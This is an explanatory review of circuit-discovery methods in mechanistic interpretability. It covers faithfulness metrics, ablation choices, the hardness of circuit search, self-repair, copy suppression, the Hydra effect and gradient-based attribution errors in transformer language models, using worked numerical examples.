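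In the competition, the integer-programming entry had especially good CMD scores. Because the same edge can help on some prompts and hurt on others, its designers recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. On multiple choice with Llama 3.1, however, it scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09. The averaged method had the best CPR, with 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small against 1.85 for EAP-IG. DiscoGP does not appear in either set of results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which changes how gradients pass through the network, had the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and came second on the other two.

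A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, typically because they leave out components such as the negative name movers. Such circuits perform the task well but describe the model inaccurately.

CMD gives very little weight to small circuits, since circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range of $k$. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% and everything from 5% upwards would score about 0.03, the same as EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small. Yet Hanna and colleagues hoped to interpret circuits with 1–2% of the edges.

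*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components with negative effects. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower $f$. The objection is fair for methods that rank edges by absolute score, but a selection rule can solve the problem, as the integer-programming work did by fixing the share of edges with positive scores.

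A better search also helps only if the criterion ranks better circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts. Some disagreement between the two measures is inevitable, because a small shift in probabilities can change the top answer while a large one may not.

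### How hard the search is

GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges, each of which can be kept or removed, so there are $2^{32{,}491}$ candidate subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. Limiting the search to circuits with exactly 1% of the edges still leaves more than $10^{780}$ candidates.

Searching the space of subgraphs for a circuit can be computationally hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. Their basic problem is to find, given a network $M$, an input $x$ and a limit $u$, a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as $M$ on $x$. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case.

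If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, even checking a proposed circuit is hard, because some untested input might expose a difference. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. They suggest that the gap helps explain why circuits that look accurate on a dataset often fail outside it.

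The problem stays hard even for networks with few layers, and replacing zero ablation with patching does not make it easier. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker but feasible goal. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break that behaviour. The search starts with the full network and deletes neurons one by one. If the empty network gives a different output from the full one, some deletion must be the first to change the output. The neurons present just before that deletion form a quasi-minimal circuit, though many of them may be superfluous.

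Adolfi and colleagues think that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding a minimal circuit, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary so much with the task and settings.

These are worst-case results, and a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. Their theorems apply most directly to neuron-level searches in the MLP blocks of a transformer, and less directly to searches over whole attention heads.

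### Are heads and neurons the right variables?

Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the fact that the low-level graph is known. They compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, where a complete list of tiny interactions would explain very little. On their view, the computation graph is a starting point, and the task is to find higher-level variables that people can understand and that have the right causal relations to one another. Such a variable may be a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons that also help to represent other things, rather than a single head or neuron.

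The second half of *MIB* tests methods for finding such variables. One candidate is the carried 1 in an addition problem. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the sum carries a 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If certain features of the residual stream represent the carry, copying them from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should change the answer to 32. The most successful method, distributed alignment search, starts from a proposed algorithm and learns which directions in activation space behave like its variables. Sparse autoencoders, which look for features without such a proposal, did no better than using individual neurons.

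This is a serious objection to treating any list of heads and edges as a finished explanation. Wang and colleagues went beyond such a list and worked out what each type of head in the IOI circuit does. But researchers keep the experimental advantage despite the objection, because once they have defined a variable as a function of the activations, the network's equations still determine what happens when they change it.

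However, the computation graph no longer gives the arrows between the new variables, and it may not give their order either. Geiger and colleagues note that combining variables can create cycles even when the original graph has none. If one new variable draws on layers 1 and 3 and another on layer 2, each may affect the other. The argument that two different subgraphs cannot be Markov equivalent relied on a fixed order, so it holds for the computation graph but not necessarily for a graph of such variables.

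## Two meanings of faithfulness

Causal faithfulness relates a probability distribution to the true graph behind it. Researchers have to assume it because they don't have that graph. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) replaces it with a milder condition, which is still an assumption but allows cancelling paths and is enough to identify a graph from hard interventions.

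Circuit faithfulness relates a proposed subgraph to the output of the model it came from. Researchers can measure this relation because they have both the subgraph and the output.

| | Causal faithfulness | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | A distribution and its true graph | A circuit's output and the full model's |
| Role | An assumption behind the search | A measurement that guides or checks the search |
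| Value | Holds or fails | A number that depends on the task, metric and ablation |

The word also has a third use, for a language model's stated reasoning when it matches the reasoning the model actually used.

### Scores for circuits

Wang and colleagues write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ for that of the full model. For their IOI circuit, the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is 0.46, or 13% of $F(M)$, which gives the circuit a score of 87%. Both this score and Hanna and colleagues' normalised version can exceed 100%, and a circuit at 130% is as far from the model as one at 70%.

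A circuit can get a perfect score based on two logits and still have a large KL divergence from the model, because KL divergence covers every possible next token. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 0.6 and John 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.06 and 0.01. Mary is six times as likely as John in both cases, so the logit differences are equal and the circuit scores 100%. But the circuit has moved most of the probability to other tokens, and the KL divergence is about 1.27 if those tokens keep their relative proportions.

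The scores also differ in whether errors on separate prompts can cancel. They cannot cancel under KL divergence, because it is never negative. With an average logit difference, too large a value on one prompt can offset too small a value on another. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoid this by taking the absolute difference between circuit and model on each prompt before averaging.

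### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can match the model and still leave out components that the model uses, as the backup name movers showed. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it goes on matching the model when both lose the same components. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. It is minimal if every component $v$ matters in some situation, so that for some $K$ the score

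$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they chose $K$ greedily to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore far from complete. It did better on minimality, where every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

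They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it is more faithful than the circuit they published. Removing random subsets or whole classes showed that it was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

Many later papers use a test that takes less compute, which ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the model can still do the task, the circuit is missing something. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls this measurement completeness, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls it necessity, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls it "kill". The test covers only one of the subsets $K$ in Wang and colleagues' definition, the whole circuit.

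Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests that need no search over subsets. Two hand-built circuits behaved as expected. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, the induction circuit passed two of the three strictest tests, and the Docstring circuit passed the one for minimality. Removing 20% of the edges from two circuits made little difference to how well they matched the model.

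### All four combinations

Neither kind of faithfulness implies the other. Suppose an input X feeds three components, D, P and Q, each of which copies X and adds its own noise. Consider two networks with different outputs:

$$Y = D + 3P + 3Q + N_Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y = D + 3P - 3Q + N_Y.$$

X and the noise terms are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The example needs noise because a fully deterministic network, such as a transformer, already violates causal faithfulness.

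The first network satisfies causal faithfulness. The second violates it because the effects of X through P and Q cancel, leaving $Y = D + 3N_P - 3N_Q + N_Y$. X and Y are then independent given D, even though the paths through P and Q are open.

To score circuits, let X = 1 be the clean input and X = 0 the corrupted one, and let the metric be the average output. Components outside the circuit take their average value on the corrupted input, which is 0. The full networks give 7 and 1, and the normalised scores are:

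| Circuit | First network (causal faithfulness holds) | Second network (causal faithfulness fails) |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.86 | 0 |
| D alone | 0.14 | 1 |

In the second network, D alone scores perfectly because the two paths it leaves out cancel each other. Adding only P raises the score to 4, adding only Q lowers it to −2, and adding both brings it back to 1. The other criteria don't reveal the omission either. Removing D lowers the score of both the circuit and the full network to 0, so D counts as complete, minimal and necessary. The circuit with all three components is also complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' definitions.

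Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, found the same problem with two components, one that always outputs −1 and one that always outputs +1. They regard the pair as superfluous and conclude that a minimality test should try removing groups of components as well as single ones. They also point out that, oddly, a circuit containing only one of the two fails the completeness criterion, but removing that component makes the circuit complete.

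Leaving out their pair is reasonable because it never responds to the input, but P and Q do respond. If some new kind of input changed P but not Q, the output would change three times as much as P, and a researcher who knew only about D would not expect that.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these scores are fragile. They list six choices that go into any score, including which values to substitute and whether to ablate at every token position. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

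Changing these choices moved the IOI circuit's score far from 87%. Resampling instead of using mean ablation lowered the score, as did ablating at every position instead of only those outside the circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised it. The version closest to the circuit's original description, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means.

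The score also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so even where the average is good, the circuit and the model differ on many prompts.

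Some of this sensitivity reflects a real difference in what the circuit has to do. One of the tiny transformers in Conmy and colleagues' tests calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. The edge from the input to its attention head supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation removes this information and resampling preserves it, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. ACDC did poorly with resampling on these models because the reference circuits included edges that only zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues left those edges out, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

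Researchers can therefore choose an ablation to suit their question. Studying how GPT-2 recognises that the next word should be a name requires zero ablation, whereas mean ablation holds that step fixed and tests how the model picks the right name. Other choices, such as how many prompts to average over, can't be justified this way. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that reports six diagnostics rather than a single score.

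### When the score favours the worse circuit

As the previous section mentioned, Geng and colleagues found that when two circuits are equally large, the one with the better KL divergence score sometimes matches fewer of the model's answers. In those cases, choosing by this score lowered the match by an average of 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points, depending on the discovery method. With 100 test prompts and three substitute prompts for each, that is about three to six answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt, so some of these cases may be due to chance.

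Losses were larger with other ablations. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by randomly swapping edges in and out of known circuits. On Greater-Than, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, where the average loss was 25.5 points. However, the experiment always used resampling to decide which circuit was better, so the zero-ablation result is partly a disagreement between two ablations. Miller and colleagues' work would lead us to expect such a disagreement.

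Their explanation is that replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because the replacements happen not to disrupt it. To test this, they took 100 reversals that had appeared on two separate sets of prompts and restored the model's original signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher, and it continued to do so on new prompts. In 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

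This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the problem, although each ranking had many chances to flip because the search covered up to 50 random sets of connections per case. The evidence doesn't show which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism.

### Optimal ablation

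Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to reduce the damage that replacements cause. Ablating a component can hurt the model in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, and researchers want to measure the effect of this deletion. It can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, a resampled activation might signal a name that isn't in the sentence.

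Their method replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm. If $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ when component $A$ has the value $a$, the expected loss is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

and optimal ablation uses the value $a^*$ that minimises $g$. Zero and mean ablation each use a particular constant, so their losses cannot be lower than $g(a^*)$. Resampling from an unrelated prompt draws $a$ at random, so its expected loss is an average of values of $g$, none of which is below $g(a^*)$. Since $a^*$ contains no information about the individual prompt, any extra loss from these other methods must come from spoofing.

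That extra loss is large. For the median component on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. Circuits found by hand also compared better with automated ones under optimal ablation. With older ablations, automated searches found IOI circuits that were smaller than the hand-made one and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

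However, Li and Janson fit the constants by gradient descent on prompts from the task, so the constants can supply anything that all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name. The constants also depend on which components the circuit leaves out, which makes the method impractical for ACDC and EAP. Optimal ablation also does not solve the problem of cancelling paths. In the second network above, D alone still gives the right average output, and if we remove the noise, its output matches the full network's exactly.

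### Errors that average out

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a more detailed hypothesis about what information each component carries. It replaces activations with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, then checks whether the average loss stays the same. The test is usually demanding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

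Yet a false hypothesis can pass. Suppose the inputs are pairs of random bits and the right answer is 1 when the bits differ. A poor model simply outputs the first bit, and a mistaken researcher thinks that it outputs the second. Causal scrubbing then replaces the first bit at random, since the hypothesis treats it as irrelevant:

| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
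|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 in both columns, so the hypothesis appears to explain the model's performance completely, even though it is wrong about the output for half the inputs.

The same thing can happen with a model that does much better than chance. Suppose the task is to add a list of numbers whose last entry is either −1 or +1, and the model's answer is always 2 too high. A false hypothesis claims that the model ignores the last entry. Replacing that entry at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, which a simulation with 10,000 replacements confirmed.

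These failures depend on the model making mistakes. If its loss were already as low as possible on every input, no replacement could lower the loss on one input to offset an increase on another. Comparing outputs on each input also reveals that both hypotheses are false, since scrubbing changes the output by 0.5 on average in the first example and by 1 in the second. Using the average loss can still be reasonable when a researcher wants to explain average performance, because comparing outputs on each input penalises a hypothesis for leaving out random noise that has no effect on the average.

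Cancelling paths are a different problem from the scrubbing examples, where the errors offset each other across inputs but are visible on each input. When two paths cancel, their effects offset each other within a single run, so looking at inputs one at a time doesn't help.

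## Cancelling pathways in transformers

The earlier examples were invented, with coefficients chosen to make the paths cancel exactly. Trained transformers also contain paths that oppose each other, but they usually cancel only partly.

### Total effects and path effects

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and a variable's total effect is the sum of these products over all its paths to the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early component P that adds x to a logit, and a later component N that reads P and adds −0.7x to the same logit. P's total effect is x − 0.7x = 0.3x, so zero-ablating P also removes N's contribution and lowers the logit by only 0.3x.

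In a nonlinear network, the path effects may not add up to the total effect. Suppose A and B both copy P, and the output is A × B. Lowering P from 1 to 0 through either path alone lowers the output by 1, but so does lowering it through both. If P instead rises from 0 to 1, neither path alone changes the output, but together they raise it by 1. A path effect is therefore defined only relative to the values on the other paths.

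Some exact accounting is still possible, because a transformer's final residual stream is a plain sum. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define a component's direct effect as the change in the output when the component changes and every other component keeps its original value. When a researcher ablates a head and lets the rest of the network respond, the logit changes by the head's own direct effect, plus any changes in the direct effects of later components, plus a correction for normalisation. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as everything except the head's own part:

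$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### Copy suppression

The negative name mover heads of the IOI circuit lower the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what head 10.7, the stronger of them, does on ordinary text. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love", and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

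Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7% of them, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything except this behaviour from the head's direct effect, and the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

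In the IOI task, the name movers raise the logit of Mary, and head 10.7 lowers it in response. Each name mover in layer 9 therefore has a positive direct path to the output and a negative path through 10.7. Ablating the name movers removes the prediction that 10.7 was suppressing, so 10.7 lowers the logit less, which offsets part of the drop. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to 10.7 and the other negative head, 11.10.

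Most of the rest comes from the backup name movers, which have no large negative effect in the intact model. The name movers reduce the backups' attention to the names, so when the name movers are removed, the backups attend to the names more and copy them. The backups seem to respond to something other than the prediction of Mary. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises Mary's logit from the signal reaching the backups, most of the backups behaved much as before.

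It is less clear why a model would learn to suppress its own predictions. The direct effect of head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads guard against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues also consider that the head may have formed to correct crude copying by early layers, with better calibration as a side effect.

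### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with activations from other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Later MLP blocks, which had been lowering the top answer's score, also lowered it less after the ablation.

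In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed more of the response to early ablations, and MLPs contributed more to late ones. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs that had stopped erasing. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads form because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

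McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to separate erasure from repair. In both, a component x copies the input u, and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$:

$$f = -x \ \ \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \ \ \text{(self-repair)}.$$

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both models. Under erasure, y was already 0 because $f$ cancelled x. Under self-repair, y was already u, and $f$ contributed nothing before the intervention. The paths cancel in the intact network only under erasure, but a researcher who compares y before and after the ablation measures a total effect of zero in both cases.

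### Self-repair and normalisation

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating single heads in several model families. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Even heads in the last layer of one model showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP came after them.

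The only thing left to respond was the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. Dividing by the smaller number $S'$ then enlarges everything that remains, including the other components' support for the correct token:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

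Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the missing 0.5, even though nothing in the network has taken over the head's function.

Normalisation compensated for very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most, averaged across many layers. Rushing and Nanda warn against treating this figure as precise, and calculating it required capping each token's share between 0 and 100%. In places they also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

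Another part of the self-repair came from a few MLP neurons that behave like N in the opening example. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

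### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, and that ablation only releases this opposition. They varied the size of the intervention to test this, because a single ablation can't show whether the response changes proportionally or in a step.

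The paper's main task is to judge statements true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs in a single detail, and the score is the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the paper identifies a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that accounts for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = \tfrac12(a(x) + a(x'))$ and the contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, setting the neuron to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

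$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

This λ is unrelated to the threshold in strong faithfulness. The intact model is at λ = 1. At λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value. For a neuron with activations of 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4 and the contrast is −4, so zero ablation is a dose of λ = −2, well past the complete reversal at λ = −1. Resampling and mean ablation also give different doses on different prompts, which may be one reason self-repair looks so noisy.

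To measure how a later component $r$ responds, Ahmad and colleagues put one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to dose λ on the prompt, and to the mirror-image dose on its partner. Let both runs continue.
2. On the prompt, with the core still at dose λ, replace $r$'s activation with the one it had in the partner's run.
3. Record how much of the verdict margin this replacement removes. Call it $E_r(\lambda)$, the contribution of $r$ at that dose.

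A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their proposed law is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how $r$'s contribution changes with the core's signal, and the intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes from other sources. A component is a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive. For example, one of Gemma's neurons has a slope of −0.73 and an intercept of −0.33 on true statements. According to the fitted line, this neuron lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 at the midpoint, and raises it by 0.40 when the core's signal is reversed.

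This law would hold exactly in a linear network. The core's activations on the two prompts differ by λ times the original contrast, so the difference in $r$ has a part proportional to λ and a constant part. The experiment therefore tests whether real components respond roughly linearly to changes of normal size.

Of the 81 later components tested (mostly single neurons, with some directions built from weight matrices), 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off. The ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose ones that directly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

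They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. These predictions explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the lines' weighted squared error. The response levelled off beyond −1, so the law holds only within the core's normal range.

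Components whose input weights more closely matched the direction in which the core writes also tended to have larger slopes (rank correlation 0.73). This supports the idea that the coupling exists before anyone intervenes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest. The two results are compatible because removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas swapping a neuron's value for its partner's need not.

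Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, larger than those of the five backup name movers combined. The three exceptions were two other backups, whose slopes were indistinguishable from zero, and 11.10, which had a curved response. None of the heads that the intervention could not reach passed the test.

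### Opposition or backup

A negative slope does not by itself show that a component opposes the core in the intact model. Consider three invented components, the last of which switches on when the dose falls below ¼:

| Contribution at dose λ | 1 | ½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight (own = 0, γ = −1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inhibited backup (own = 1, γ = −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
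| Switched backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating the core from λ = 1 to λ = 0 raises all three contributions by 1, so the measured self-repair is the same in each case. The inhibited backup fits the law and has a negative slope, which makes it a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition. But it doesn't oppose anything in the intact model, where the core only inhibits it.

The IOI backups look like inhibited backups, because McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers reduce the backups' attention to names. Head 10.7, in contrast, lowers the model's score for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues are right that the backups' coupling is already active before any ablation, but calling it opposition goes too far, except for components that contribute negatively at λ = 1, as their main example in each of the four larger models does.

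*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that backups lie dormant until damage occurs. Removing three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the IOI logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. The paper proves that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. Finding such a backup therefore requires removing the primary components first.

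Weakening the core slightly would separate the two accounts. If the coupling is already active, the later component should change a little, whereas a switched backup should not change until the weakening reaches some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues' closest dose to the intact model is ½, so finer steps between ½ and 1 would help. The doses between 1 and −1, where the law holds, also keep the core within its normal range. A backup that responds only when the core's output is missing or abnormal might not switch on at any of these doses, so ruling it out would require a second series, running from the normal value down to zero.

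Researchers have also found evidence of opposition without using ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the vectors from adjacent layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart did not. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on.

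Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one by scaling the earlier layer's output as the later layer received it. Doubling that output increased the opposition, and the relationship was close to linear. Removing it could turn opposition into support, especially in early layers, with the later layer adding some of what was missing. The same smooth response can therefore look like erasure in the intact model and like repair after an ablation. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the IOI results. A negative cosine similarity also doesn't establish that the two layers have opposite effects on any particular behaviour.

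### Cancellation in gradient estimates

Cancelling paths cause extra problems for methods that estimate patching effects from gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching, which scores components as EAP scores edges. The gradient at a component is the exact sum of the gradients along all its paths to the output. When large path effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can be larger than their sum.

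Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but overestimates the size of the indirect one by 4%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.992 = 0.008, which is 25 times too small. The neuron then ranks so low that nobody checks it.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, disrupts the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time. For each layer $\ell$ of the $L$ layers, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and computes a new estimate $\hat I_\ell$ for every component. It then combines the absolute values:

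$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell\big|.$$

Suppose the neuron in the example is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Blocking layer 3 gives 0, blocking layer 8 gives the direct effect of 5, and blocking any one of the other ten layers gives 0.008. The combined score is 5.08/11, or about 0.46. This is more than twice the true total effect, but it is high enough for the neuron to get an exact test.

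Kramár and colleagues report direct-effect ratios, which divide a component's direct effect by its total effect, as evidence that real misses come from cancellation. They looked at the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected among the neurons of Pythia-12B on a prompt about Barcelona. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had a ratio of 0, so it had no direct effect to cancel and its miss must have another cause, perhaps two indirect paths that offset each other.

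GradDrop requires up to one extra backward pass per layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the near-cancellations tend to occur on particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. Their full method, AtP\*, also recomputes attention weights exactly, because gradients give poor estimates when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position.

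Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate itself by adding the next term of the Taylor series. If $M$ is the output score, $\delta$ the change in the component's activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Suppose a component with activation $a$ affects the output by $2a$ along one path and by $-2a - 0.3a^2$ along another. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by −0.3. The gradient at 0 is 2 − 2 = 0, so ordinary attribution patching estimates no effect. The second derivative is −0.6, and adding half of it to the estimate gives the correct change. When the activation is a vector, the second derivatives form a Hessian matrix $H$, and the correction for a change $\delta$ requires only the product $H\delta$. This product can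 be computed without building $H$, so the correction takes about three times as long as a backward pass. For large changes, where one step overshoots, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced errors by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

The added term is large relative to the first estimate when the first-order effects nearly cancel, so a researcher can also use this ratio to pick out suspicious components and correct only those. Zhang and Wang found that the relevant curvature comes mostly from the network downstream, and that a neuron's own activation function barely helps predict it. They consider earlier fixes such as AtP\* inadequate because those fixes treat only local curvature. This criticism seems fair for the recomputed attention weights, but GradDrop changes how gradients pass through whole downstream layers.

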